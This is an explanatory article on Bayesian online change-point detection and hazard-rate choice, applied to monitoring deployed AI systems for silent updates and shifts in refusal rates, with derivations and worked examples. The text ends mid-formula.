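# Bayesian change-point detection for deployed AI: do hazard rates that fit human observers fit deployment data?

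## Change points, hazard rates and the monitoring of deployed AI

Bayesian online change-point detection is a statistical method that updates, as data arrive, the probabilities of how long ago the process producing them last changed. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) set out the standard version (the Bayesian detector) and tried it on well-drilling measurements, daily returns of the Dow Jones index and the dates of coal-mining disasters. The method requires an assumption about the probability of a change at each moment, which is called the hazard rate.

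Psychologists use the same kind of model to describe how people notice changes in the world around them, and they fit hazard rates to people's behavior in experiments. Engineers and auditors who monitor deployed AI systems face a similar task, since a model may behave differently a month after its developer tested it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology held three workshops and reviewed the literature on this kind of monitoring, and it reported repeated calls for more guidance (NIST, 2026).

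For example, an assistant might refuse 2% of the requests it receives until an unannounced change raises the rate to 5%. A grader who checks 100 answers an hour would then see five refusals an hour on average instead of two. But an unchanged assistant would also occasionally produce five refusals in an hour, so it is hard to know how soon to conclude that the rate has changed.

### Where a shift comes from

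Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes monitoring as establishing whether a system's behaviour has changed, rather than whether one answer is good. Each interaction yields a score (here, refused or not), and the scores form a sequence in time. A shift is a change in the distribution of these scores, such as a lasting rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 5%, so one odd answer does not count. The cause of a shift may lie in the requests, in the model and its instructions, or in the infrastructure that serves the model.

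The requests can change while everything else stays the same. Xie lists new user populations, drifting prompts, adversarial use, and changes in the document collections a system retrieves text from. If the assistant refuses half of all questions about drug doses and 1% of everything else, its overall refusal rate rises from about 2% to about 5% when dose questions grow from 2% to 8% of traffic, even if the provider changes nothing.

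Providers also change the model itself, by further training or by storing its weights at lower precision, and they edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, call a change silent when no disclosure ties it to a named version and a date. A model's name is a poor guide to whether the model has changed. Abraham and Bucknall note that DeepSeek has kept the name "deepseek-chat" available since May 2024 while moving the model behind it through several versions. The effects that *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) attributes to such updates include more refusals of requests that a model used to accept.

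One added line in a system prompt can change how well a deployed AI performs. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a system-prompt instruction to its coding tool Claude Code to cap the length of the model's messages. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop in scores on one of them, and removed the line on April 20.

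The best-known evidence of model change comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. *Test Before You Deploy* cites this result as drift without any version change, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the study compared explicitly different versions. Kirgis and colleagues provide a clearer case in a 2026 experiment, summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). They tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

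Finally, the serving software and hardware can change a model's answers even when its weights and instructions stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such cases from August and September 2025. A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A misconfiguration on one type of chip occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable next word from consideration. The routing error affected about 0.8% of requests to one model when it began on August 5, and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, after an ordinary load-balancing change.

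These categories overlap somewhat. Abraham and Bucknall, for instance, group routing policies with system prompts and safety classifiers, while Anthropic's misrouting was an infrastructure fault. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ and because a count of refusals in live traffic mixes all three causes. An auditor can exclude the first cause by sending the same test prompt repeatedly. Chauvin and colleagues did this every hour with the single letter "x" and compared the returned log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Their method does not separate a new model from new serving software, and a fixed prompt cannot detect changes in what users ask.

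### Change points, gaps and hazard rates

A *change point* is a moment when the process producing the data switches to new parameters. In the refusal example, it might occur at 2 p.m. on a Tuesday, when the probability of a refusal jumps from 2% to 5%. Adams and MacKay assume that the observations between two change points are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that the new parameters do not depend on the old ones.

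The *run length* is the number of observations since the last change point. At 5 p.m. on that Tuesday, it is 300 graded answers. The *gap* is the number of observations between two successive change points. If the provider undoes the change at 2 p.m. on Saturday, the gap is 9,600 answers.

The *hazard rate* is the probability that a change happens at the next step, given that none has happened since the last one. Adams and MacKay compute it from the distribution of gaps:

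$$H(\tau)=\frac{P(\text{gap}=\tau)}{P(\text{gap}\geq\tau)}$$

Suppose a provider updates its model after one, two or three weeks, with equal probability. The hazard is 1/3 in the first week. If no update comes that week, two possibilities remain and the hazard is 1/2. If none comes in the second week either, the update must come in the third, and the hazard is 1. A hazard that changes with run length in this way is a *temporally structured hazard*, a term that also covers hazards that depend on the calendar or on recent events. A *constant hazard* is the same at every run length. For example, when someone rolls a die until a six comes up, the hazard is 1/6 on every roll. The average gap under a constant hazard is one divided by the hazard, which is six rolls in this case.

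Adams and MacKay used a constant hazard in all three of their examples, with average gaps between changes of 250 measurements for the well, 250 trading days for the stock index and 1,000 weeks for the mines. A constant hazard remains the usual choice without better information. *BLAST* (2025), which adapts the detector to image data, recommends building any knowledge of how changes arise into the hazard function and using a constant only when there is none.

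A hazard rate should be reported with the step it refers to, such as an hour or an answer. If a grader checks 100 answers an hour, one change per 1,000 hours is a hazard rate of 1/1,000 per hour, or 1/100,000 per answer.

### Delay against false alarms

The *detection delay* is the time, or the number of observations, between a change and the alarm. If the refusal rate jumps at 2 p.m. and the alarm sounds at 10 p.m., the delay is eight hours, or 800 graded answers. A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when nothing has changed, for example because an assistant that still refuses 2% of requests refused eight in one hour by chance.

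Much work on language models treats change detection as a comparison between two dates. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests whether a model's parameters at a later time equal those at an earlier one, and tries to keep both false alarms and missed changes rare. An hourly monitor makes such a comparison 24 times a day, so even a modest false-alarm rate per comparison produces false alarms regularly.

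The simplest monitor for the refusal example counts refusals in each hour and raises an alarm when the count reaches some threshold. If the answers are independent of one another, the binomial distribution gives its performance:

| Refusals in one hour that trigger an alarm | Average time between false alarms at 2% | Average delay after a jump to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 6 | 2.7 days | 2.6 hours |
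| 7 | 10 days | 4.3 hours |
| 8 | 45 days | 7.8 hours |

Each step down the table makes false alarms rarer and real alarms later. A monitor that adds up evidence over several hours does better on both measures, but raising its threshold still makes false alarms rarer and real alarms later. This happens because a high count looks the same whether chance or a change produced it, and the data needed to tell them apart takes time to collect.

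False alarms and late detection both cause problems. Xie's list of responses to an alarm includes recalibration, human review and suspending a feature, and no provider wants to trigger these every 20 hours because of false alarms. Late detection leaves users with a faulty system for longer. Anthropic's routing error began on August 5, 2025, and users complained early that month, but the company opened its investigation only in late August because the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The error initially affected 0.8% of requests, so it would have affected fewer than one in 100 graded answers.

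Statisticians made the trade-off precise decades ago. In Albert Shiryaev's version, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) presents it, the change comes at a random time $\Gamma$ and the alarm at a time $\tau$. The aim is to minimize the average delay $E[(\tau-\Gamma)^+]$, where an early alarm counts as zero delay, while holding the probability of an early alarm, $P(\tau<\Gamma)$, below a chosen limit. Shiryaev solved the problem for a constant hazard. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the solution, which is to compute after each observation the probability that the change has already happened, and to raise the alarm once that probability crosses a threshold. For a false-alarm limit of 5%, a threshold of 95% is enough.

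That probability depends on the hazard rate, and so an assumption about how often changes happen settles part of the trade before any data arrive. Take a single hour with eight refusals, and assume that the rate was certainly 2% until that hour began. Write $h$ for the hazard per hour and $x$ for the count. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{change}\mid x)=\frac{h\,P(x\mid\text{change})}{h\,P(x\mid\text{change})+(1-h)\,P(x\mid\text{no change})}$$

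Eight refusals in an hour are about 87 times as probable at a refusal rate of 5% as at 2%. With a hazard of one in ten, they make the probability of a change 91%; with a hazard of one in 1,000, they make it 8%. To reach 95% within one hour, a monitor needs nine refusals with the higher hazard and fourteen with the lower. The Bayesian detector can reach 95% without such an extreme hour because it carries evidence forward from one observation to the next. A higher assumed hazard still makes it more sensitive, as *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) notes, and a more sensitive detector also responds faster to chance variation.

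The tradeoff between false alarms and missed changes depends only partly on the hazard rate. It also depends on how large the change is, how many answers the grader checks, and how much a provider minds each kind of error. The provider's preference between errors should be reflected in the alarm threshold rather than in the hazard rate, which is an assumption about how often changes occur and can be wrong.

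### People as observers with a hazard rate

*Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar, 2025), a review of research on human learning, uses the same formula to describe a bakery customer whose pastry is worse than usual. It may be an ordinary bad day, or the bakery may have hired a new chef, in which case the customer's past experience is of little use. In the model, the customer weighs the two explanations using a hazard rate for new chefs, and revises their expectations more sharply when a change seems likely.

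Researchers can also infer the hazard rate that would best explain a person's behaviour. *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures* fits people's choices with a "perceived hazard rate", the rate at which a person seems to expect a hidden state to flip. Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2010), in *Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems*, extended the model to infer the hazard rate from the data, so it need not be fixed in advance. They proposed the result as an ideal observer against which to compare people and animals. Prat-Carrabin, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Human Inference in Changing Environments With Temporal Structure*, reported that people respond to the timing of changes as well as their frequency, though not optimally.

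Psychologists have hazard rates that fit human observers, and people who monitor deployed AI systems need hazard rates too. Do the rates that fit human observers also fit deployment data?

There is reason to doubt that hazard rates that fit human observers also fit deployment data. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* describes a laboratory task in which 30 people predicted the next number in a sequence. The sequence's average jumped with a hazard of 0.1 per number, except in the three trials after a change, when it could not jump. By contrast, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 years of combined observation of endpoints (an endpoint is one model served by one provider at one address), or roughly one change per 10,000 hours. At that hazard, the probability of a change is still below 1% after an hour with eight refusals.

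The two figures can't be compared directly, though, because a laboratory trial is not equivalent to an hour of traffic. Trials and hours also differ in how much each one reveals about a change. In the number task, a typical jump was about 7 to 15 times the standard deviation of the noise, so a single number was often enough to reveal the change. In the refusal example, the jump adds three refusals to an hourly count whose standard deviation is 1.4, which is a jump of about two standard deviations.

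A constant hazard rate could have the right average and still be misleading if providers make their changes on a schedule or in clusters. Whether hazard rates that fit human observers also fit deployment data has to be inferred from two separate literatures, because the experiments test people rather than monitors and the audits cover only served models.

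## How the Bayesian detector works, step by step

The earlier calculation for an hour with eight refusals assumed that the refusal rate had been 2% until that hour began. A real monitor seldom has that information. The last change may have come an hour ago or three weeks ago, and only the answers since then are evidence about the current rate. The Bayesian detector assigns a probability to every possible run length, which is the time since the last change, and updates these probabilities with each new observation.

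### One update

Let $x_t$ be observation number $t$, $x_{1:t}$ all observations up to and including that one, and $r_t$ the run length just after it. At each step the run length either grows by one or, if a change point occurs, drops to zero. Tracking only the run length keeps the calculation small, because after 20 observations there are 21 possible run lengths but over a million possible histories of change points.

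Each update starts with a prediction. If the run length was $r$ before the new observation, only the last $r$ observations are relevant, and they give the new one a predictive probability

$$\pi_t(r)=P(x_t\mid r_{t-1}=r,\ \text{the last } r \text{ observations})$$

The growth step covers the case in which the run continues. It multiplies the old probability of the run length by the predictive probability and by the chance of no change:

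$$P(r_t=r+1,\,x_{1:t})=P(r_{t-1}=r,\,x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t(r)\;[1-H(r+1)]$$

The change step covers the case in which the run ends. Any run can end, so this step adds up the contributions of all of them:

$$P(r_t=0,\,x_{1:t})=\sum_{r}P(r_{t-1}=r,\,x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t(r)\;H(r+1)$$

The hazard $H$ is evaluated at $r+1$ because a run that has reached length $r$ and ends at the next step leaves a gap of $r+1$. Adams and MacKay use $r+1$ in their derivation but print $H(r)$ in their algorithm summary. This error has no effect when the hazard is constant, but anyone who copies the summary and uses a varying hazard will evaluate it one step too early.

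The results of the growth and change steps do not yet sum to one. Their sum is the probability of all the data so far, and dividing each result by that sum gives the probability of the corresponding run length.

The last job is to prepare the next round of predictions. For refusals, two counts per run length are enough: the number of answers in the run, $n$, and the number of refusals among them, $k$. Suppose that before any data every refusal rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, an assumption that statisticians write as a Beta(1,1) prior. The probability that the next request meets a refusal is then

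$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Alami, Maillard and Féraud (2020) use the same formula, which they call the Laplace predictor, in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay*. Such counts are called sufficient statistics because they contain all the information in the data about the parameter. Many common distributions, including the Gaussian and the Poisson, have similarly short summaries, so the detector can update a few running totals with each new observation instead of rereading the old data.

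Fearnhead and Liu, in *On-line Inference for Multiple Change Points Problems* (2007), derived a similar recursion that tracks the time of the last change instead of the time since it. The two methods also differ in when they allow for a change, which affects alarms. Adams and MacKay allow for one immediately after the newest observation, before the new run has any data, whereas Fearnhead and Liu wait for the next observation and score it as the first of the new run.

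The recursion also needs a probability distribution over the initial run length. If a change point came just before the first observation, as when monitoring begins on the day of a release, the initial run length is known to be zero. An auditor who starts watching a model already in service does not know how long the current run has lasted. For that case, Adams and MacKay give each initial run length $\tau$ a probability proportional to the chance that the gap between change points exceeds $\tau$.

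### Five answers worked by hand

Suppose an assistant answers three requests and then refuses two. The detector uses a constant hazard of 0.1 and a Beta(1,1) prior, and its run length starts at zero.

Before the first request, the only possible run length is zero, and the predictive probability of an answer is 1/2. The growth step gives 1 × 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the change step gives 1 × 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives a 90% probability for run length one and 10% for run length zero.

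For the second request, the probability of an answer is 2/3 if the run already contains one answer and 1/2 if the run has no data. The growth step gives 0.9 × 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.54 for run length two and 0.1 × 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.045 for run length one. The change step gives (0.6 + 0.05) × 0.1 = 0.065 for run length zero. Dividing each value by their sum, 0.65, gives probabilities of 83.1%, 6.9% and 10%. Three more rounds complete the table.

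| After request | Run length 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, answered | 10.0% | 90.0% | | | | |
| 2, answered | 10.0% | 6.9% | 83.1% | | | |
| 3, answered | 10.0% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 78.0% | | |
| 4, refused | 10.0% | 18.7% | 7.8% | 5.4% | 58.2% | |
| 5, refused | 10.0% | 10.5% | 26.1% | 8.2% | 4.5% | 40.7% |

The longest run length in each row means no change since the start. Its probability rises as requests are answered, then falls from 78% to 58% at the first refusal, because after three answered requests and no change, the probability of a refusal was only 1/5. After the second refusal, the main alternative is a run length of two, which places the change between the last answered request and the first refused one.

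To forecast the sixth request, the detector averages the predictions for all the run lengths in the bottom row, weighting each prediction by the probability of its run length. The result is a 56% chance of refusal. Ruling out any change and pooling all five requests would give 3/7, or 43%.

### Turning run lengths into an alarm

The probability of run length zero stays at 10% in every row of the table. It would do so for any other data too. Under a constant hazard $h$, the change step gives $h$ times the sum of old probabilities multiplied by their predictions. The growth steps together give $1-h$ times the same sum. The total is therefore the sum itself, and normalising leaves

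$$P(r_t=0\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{h\sum_r P(r_{t-1}=r,\,x_{1:t-1})\,\pi_t(r)}{\sum_r P(r_{t-1}=r,\,x_{1:t-1})\,\pi_t(r)}=h$$

This is because run length zero refers to a change after the newest observation, and no data about such a change exist yet. With a hazard of 0.1, an alarm set to sound when the probability of a change "now" exceeds 50% would never sound. Alami and colleagues write that the original algorithm "performs no detection at all", because it estimates the time since the last change but does not decide whether a change has occurred.

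Some later versions, including *BLAST*, score the newest observation as the first of the new run, as Fearnhead and Liu do, but still call this run length zero. This is why run lengths in *BLAST* can drop to zero after a change. The probability of the newest run does vary under this convention, but it makes a poor alarm by itself. In the example, it would be 7% after the third request, 21% after the first refusal and 12% after the second. It falls after the second refusal, even though that refusal is further evidence of a change, because the most plausible change point is then two requests back.

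A workable alarm therefore adds up the probability of several short run lengths. In the table, the probability of a run length of two or less rises from 22% to 36% and then 47% as the refusals come in. Fearnhead describes an alarm of this type in *Exact and Efficient Bayesian Inference for Multiple Changepoint problems*. He and Peter Clifford had used it in 2003 on the well-drilling data, and it declared a change when the probability that one had occurred within the last 10 measurements exceeded 0.9.

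That rule found 16 changes, but Fearnhead's later analysis of the complete series, with the same hazard of 1/250, suggested around 40. Nobody knows the true number. Fearnhead considers the rule conservative, and it also used only the measurements available up to each moment.

The window of short run lengths has to be narrow compared with the average gap between changes. When the data are uninformative, the ten shortest run lengths hold about 4% of the probability with a hazard of 1/250. With a hazard of 0.1 they hold 65%, so a rule based on their total probability would be most of the way to its threshold without any evidence of a change.

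The other common approach is to track the most probable run length, which normally grows by one at each step, and raise an alarm when it falls. In the worked example, it reaches five after the fifth request. If the assistant refuses the sixth request as well, run length three has a probability of 31% and run length six has 28%, so the most probable run length falls from five to three. BLAST's experiments use the same signal. Alami and colleagues turned a similar comparison into a formal test, which raises an alarm as soon as a later starting point for the current run has more weight than the one in use, and then restarts the calculation.

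How good can any such rule be? Alami and colleagues restate a known lower limit on the average delay for yes-or-no data. If the chance of a false alarm before the change must stay below a small number $\delta$, the average delay is at least about

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\theta_2\log\frac{\theta_2}{\theta_1}+(1-\theta_2)\log\frac{1-\theta_2}{1-\theta_1}}$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the rates before and after. For a jump from 2% to 5% and $\delta$ = 1%, this comes to about 280 answers, or nearly three hours at 100 answers an hour. They proved that their restarted version matches the limit. For the original detector, they described the analysis of false alarms and delay as an open problem.

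A monitor can also wait for more data before deciding whether a change has occurred. Byrd, Nghiem and Cao (2017), in *Lagged Exact Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Parameter Estimation*, found that the changes detected by the standard recursion were unstable, so they use later data to revise the run length from a few steps ago. This lengthens the detection delay, but the worked example shows why it helps. The probability of a change between the third and fourth requests rises from 10% after the third request to 21% after the fourth and 31% after the fifth.

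Adams and MacKay did not set an alarm in their three demonstrations. They modelled the well data, 4,050 measurements of magnetic response, as Gaussian with a mean that jumps. They modelled stock returns from July 1972 to June 1975 with a variance that jumps. The third demonstration used weekly counts of coal-mining explosions that killed ten or more men between 1851 and 1962, which they modelled with a rate that jumps.

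The plots of run-length probabilities also mark events such as the 1973 oil embargo and the Coal Mines Regulations Act of 1887. In the well data, the drops in run length matched the visible jumps. These examples show that the same recursion works with quite different kinds of data, but they don't include measured detection delays or false-alarm rates.

### One-phase and two-phase gaps

With a constant hazard, the gaps between changes follow a geometric distribution. At a hazard of 0.05, the average gap is 20 observations, but the most common gap is one observation, and 23% of gaps last five observations or fewer. For an AI provider, this means another change is as likely the morning after a release as it is a month later, if there has been no change in between.

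Now suppose that the provider must first build each new version and then test it, and that the update ships when testing ends. At every step, the phase in progress ends with probability $q$. For the gap to equal $g$, the building phase must end at one of the first $g-1$ steps, the testing phase must end at step $g$, and nothing may end at the other $g-2$ steps. This gives

$$P(\text{gap}=g)=(g-1)\,q^2(1-q)^{g-2}$$

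For the gap to be at least $g$, either no phase or only the first has ended in the first $g-1$ steps:

$$P(\text{gap}\geq g)=(1-q)^{g-1}+(g-1)\,q\,(1-q)^{g-2}$$

Dividing the first expression by the second gives the hazard:

$$H(g)=\frac{(g-1)\,q^2}{(1-q)+(g-1)\,q}$$

The hazard is $q$ multiplied by the probability that building has finished, given that no update has shipped. With $q$ = 0.1, the average gap is again 20, but the hazard starts at zero and climbs towards 0.1.

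| Run length so far | Hazard at the next step, two phases | Average wait for the next change, two phases | Hazard at the next step, constant | Average wait, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.053 | 14.7 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.069 | 13.1 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.092 | 10.8 | 0.05 | 20 |

Only 8% of two-phase gaps last five observations or fewer. Both distributions belong to the negative binomial family, which Fearnhead recommends and which allows any whole number of phases. More phases mean fewer very short gaps. Psychologists have also tested people using rising hazards.

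If gaps have two phases, a detector with the matching hazard is less prone to false alarms soon after a change and quicker to respond later. Suppose the current run length is known and a new observation is 20 times as probable under fresh parameters as under the current ones. With a constant hazard of 0.05, the probability that a change came just before the observation is 51%, however long the run has lasted. With the two-phase hazard, it is 27% if the change would end a run of three observations and 64% if it would end a run of 40. The same unusual answer should therefore count for less the day after an update than when the next update is due. If the provider makes changes in quick succession, however, the low early hazard makes the monitor slower to detect them.

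The matching hazard can also be used to forecast changes. Agudelo-España, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Online Prediction of Change Points*, extended the detector to estimate the number of steps left until the next change. Part of their motivation came from sleep research, where sounds played to a sleeper help only during the upswing of a slow brain wave, so the equipment has to anticipate the wave. They show that under a constant hazard, past data don't change the forecast. Under a hazard that varies with run length, knowing how long the current run has lasted improves the forecast. An auditor with such a forecast could run fewer test prompts just after an update and more when another is likely.

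An alarm based on the probability of run length zero still fails when the hazard rises with run length. That probability is now an average of the hazards at all possible run lengths, weighted by how plausible each is after the newest observation, so with $q$ = 0.1 it can never exceed 10%. It also falls when there is evidence of a recent change, because that evidence shifts weight to short run lengths, where the hazard is low.

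The starting assumption also matters more with a rising hazard. The hazard at the first step is zero if the auditor assumes that a change came just before the first observation, but 0.05 (one divided by the average gap) if the auditor uses Adams and MacKay's spread of initial run lengths.

### What the model assumes

The detector assumes that changes are abrupt. A refusal rate that rises gradually from 2% to 5% over a month has no change point, and the recursion can only approximate the drift as a series of small jumps. The detector also assumes that the family of distributions stays the same and only its parameters change. This doesn't limit it for refusals, because a single rate fully describes any yes-or-no variable. For a quality score, however, it could miss a change in the distribution's shape that leaves the average the same. Fearnhead and Liu relax this second assumption by selecting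 each run's model from a list.

Live traffic could easily break the assumption that observations within a run are independent. If one user sends 20 near-identical requests and the assistant refuses them all, the detector treats the refusals as 20 separate pieces of evidence when they are closer to one, and it may report a change that never happened.

Assuming that observations within a run are independent is convenient but not necessary. The recursion needs only a predictive probability for the next observation given the earlier ones in the same run, and independence between runs. Fearnhead and Liu ran their version on data in which each value depends on up to three values before it. *Confirmatory Bayesian Online Change Point Detection in the Covariance Structure* (2019) allows correlation over longer stretches by modelling each run as a Gaussian process, which specifies how strongly any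 two observations in the run are related. The paper also warns that poorly chosen settings for the process or the hazard make the run-length probabilities imprecise.

The detector also assumes that each change draws new parameters from the same prior, independently of the old ones. When a provider rolls back a bad update, the old refusal rate returns, but the detector has to learn it again, starting from the prior. In *Efficient Bayesian analysis of multiple changepoint models with dependence across segments*, Fearnhead and Liu (2011) let the parameters of one run depend on those of the run before, but this requires an approximate calculation.

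The choice of prior affects how fast the detector can respond. Beta(1,1) suits a worked example, but it sets the expected refusal rate at the start of a new run to 50%. A Beta(1,19) prior sets it to 5%, and makes a run of 20 requests with one refusal at a particular place more than five times as probable as Beta(1,1) does. After a real jump from 2% to 5%, a detector using Beta(1,1) therefore needs enough extra evidence to offset that factor before the new run becomes more probable than the old one.

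The standard recursion assumes that the hazard is known in advance and depends only on run length, although other researchers have extended it to learn the hazard from the data. The standard form can't represent a release calendar, because a change due every first Tuesday depends on the date, not on the time since the last change. Fearnhead and Liu call it straightforward to let the length of a run depend on when it starts, which would cover part of this. Run length is also measured in observations, not hours, so if traffic quadruples while the provider makes changes as often as before, the hazard per answer should fall to a quarter of its old value.

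### Cost and pruning

The list of possible run lengths grows by one with every observation, and each update processes the whole list. After a year of 100 answers an hour, it would have about 876,000 entries. Most of these have almost no probability, so implementations drop them. Adams and MacKay suggest cutting off the tail of the distribution once its total probability is below $10^{-4}$, which reduces the average computation per update, making it roughly proportional to the average run length. Byrd and colleagues describe a common alternative that sets every value below about $10^{-5}$ to zero. BLAST suggests a fixed upper limit on the run length when the series is long.

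Fearnhead and Liu instead prune partly at random, keeping every possibility whose weight is above a threshold and a random selection of the rest. Their method raises the weights of the randomly kept possibilities so that pruning leaves each possibility's weight unchanged on average. On the chemical composition of 35 million bases of human DNA, grouped into windows, it kept an average of 117 possibilities per step where the full recursion would have needed over 3,500, and the analysis took six seconds on a desktop computer. Any pruning can drop the right change point before enough evidence for it has built up, and later data cannot bring it back. Fearnhead and Liu spread the randomly kept possibilities over time so that a nearby change point should remain, which keeps the timing error small.

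This danger becomes severe when changes are rare. Chauvin and colleagues' audit suggests a rate of roughly one change per 10,000 hours. At 100 answers an hour, the hazard is then one in a million per answer, so every new run starts with a probability of about $10^{-6}$. A rule that zeroes everything below $10^{-5}$ would delete each new run as soon as it appeared, and the detector would never report a change, however large. Hourly counts avoid the problem because the hazard per step is then $10^{-4}$. Random pruning reduces it because a new run below the threshold still has some chance of surviving. With fixed pruning, the threshold has to be well below the hazard.

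## What a wrong or unknown hazard rate costs

The Bayesian detector needs a hazard rate before any data arrive, and often the only one available is a guess. Wilson and colleagues warn that the detector's predictions can depend strongly on the rate chosen.

For the five requests worked by hand earlier (three answered, then two refused), a detector with a hazard of 0 pools all five and forecasts a 43% chance that the assistant refuses the sixth. The forecast rises to 56% with a hazard of 0.1 and 59% with a hazard of 0.5, because the detector gives more weight to the two recent refusals. At 0.9 it drops to 52%, close to the prior's 50%, because the detector assumes the process changes at nine steps out of ten, so even the latest refusal is probably out of date.

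### From hazard to delay

Before the data arrive, the odds that a change happens at one particular observation are $h/(1-h)$. To bring those odds up to even, the data must supply evidence of $\log\frac{1-h}{h}$, measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If each observation after the change supplies $I$ nats on average, the detector needs about

$$n\approx\frac{\log\frac{1-h}{h}}{I}$$

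observations to reach even odds.

For yes-or-no data, $I$ is the denominator of the lower limit that Alami and colleagues restate. If the refusal rate jumps from 2% to 5%, $I$ is only 0.0163 nats per response, because each refusal adds 0.92 nats of evidence for a change, each answered request subtracts 0.03, and at a refusal rate of 5% the two nearly cancel.

With a hazard rate of 1/19 per answer, which is in the range that laboratory tasks use, reaching even odds that a change has occurred takes 2.9 nats of evidence, or about 180 answers. With a hazard rate of one in a million per answer, it takes 13.8 nats, or about 850 answers, which is 8.5 hours at 100 answers an hour.

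The first hazard is more than 50,000 times the second, but the delays differ by a factor of less than five because the delay depends on the logarithm of the hazard. Dividing the assumed hazard by ten adds 2.3 nats to the evidence required, which in this example means about 140 more answers, or nearly an hour and a half.

The size of the change matters far more than the hazard rate. If the refusal rate jumps from 2% to 50%, each answer supplies 1.27 nats, and 11 answers are enough even with a hazard of one in a million. In the number-prediction task described earlier, a typical jump was at least seven times the standard deviation of the noise. With a jump of seven standard deviations, a single number supplies 24.5 nats, enough for an observer who assumed one change in a million to detect it. The hazard rate matters most when changes are small compared with the noise, as in the earlier refusal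 example.

The rule underestimates the delay by treating both refusal rates as known. A detector that starts each new run with a Beta(1,1) prior must also learn the new rate, so it needs about 4 more nats of evidence, or some 250 more answers. The rule also errs in the other direction, because it considers only one possible change point. A real detector adds up the evidence for neighbouring change points too, so it reaches even odds sooner than the rule predicts.

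### Converting a hazard rate between time scales

Changes happen in time, whatever the sampling rate. *Sufficiency Theorem and Closed-Form Posterior for a Windowed Change Point Detection Task* (2026) models an observer who hears clicks arriving at random and must report a change in their rate within a deadline. The hazard is constant in continuous time, which makes the waiting time for the change exponential. With a rate of $\lambda$ changes per hour, the probability of a change between two observations that are $\Delta t$ hours apart is

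$$h=1-e^{-\lambda\,\Delta t}\approx\lambda\,\Delta t$$

where the approximation holds when changes are rare. For a system that changes once in 10,000 hours, the hazard of one in a million per answer becomes about 1/420 for a test run once a day.

Traffic varies within a day, so the hazard per answer should vary with it. A monitor can compute $h$ from the time since the previous answer. *Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments* (Radillo, Veliz-Cuba and colleagues, 2016) scales the probability of a change with the time between observations in the same way.

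Now suppose someone copies the laboratory value of 1/19 into a monitor as a hazard per answer. At 100 answers an hour, it implies more than five changes every hour. Let the monitor start with an assistant that certainly refuses 2% of requests, look for a jump to 5%, and raise an alarm when the probability of a change reaches 95%. In the form that *Quickest Change Detection* gives to Shiryaev's method, the odds $\Lambda$ that the change has already happened follow

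$$\Lambda_n=\frac{\Lambda_{n-1}+h}{1-h}\,L_n$$

where $L_n$ is the probability of the latest outcome after the change divided by its probability before. It is 2.5 for a refusal and 0.969 for an answered request. (Some of the printed versions have 1 in place of the $h$ in the numerator. That formula belongs to the odds divided by $h$, and using it here would overstate the odds enormously when changes are rare.)

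Each answered request lowers the odds by 3%, but the division by $1-h$ raises them by 5.6%, so the odds rise even if the assistant never refuses anything. After 16 answered requests in a row, the monitor's probability of a change is above 50%, and after 97 it raises an alarm. Any refusal only makes the alarm come sooner, so it comes within an hour whatever the assistant does. If changes really occur once in a million answers and the monitor restarts after each alarm, it produces more than 10,000 false alarms for every real change.

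*Quickest Change Detection* describes the general condition for this failure. When $|\log(1-h)|$ is much larger than the information per observation, the prior contributes more than the data, and the best rule is close to a timer that ignores the data. Here $|\log(1-h)|$ is 0.054 and the information per observation is 0.0163. A timer based on the prior alone would go off after 56 answers.

Using 1/19 as the hourly hazard rate would be a less extreme mistake, since it implies a change every 19 hours on average. That rate would still be about 500 times too high for a system that changes once every 10,000 hours.

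### False alarms when the error is smaller

The table shows the effect of an assumed hazard that is wrong by a factor of ten, rather than tens of thousands. It uses the same 95% alarm threshold (odds of 19 to 1) and the same 100 answers an hour.

| Assumed hazard per answer | Average gap it implies | Estimated delay after a jump to 5% | Average time between false alarms, at least about |
|---|---|---|---|
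| 1 in 10,000 | 100 hours | 7.4 hours | 79 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 hours | 8.9 hours | 2.2 years |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 hours | 10.3 hours | 22 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 100,000 hours | 11.7 hours | 217 years |

The delays come from the leading term of a bound that Tartakovsky (2015) proved in *On Asymptotic Optimality in Sequential Changepoint Detection*. For a constant hazard, that term is

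$$\frac{\log(A/h)}{I+|\log(1-h)|}$$

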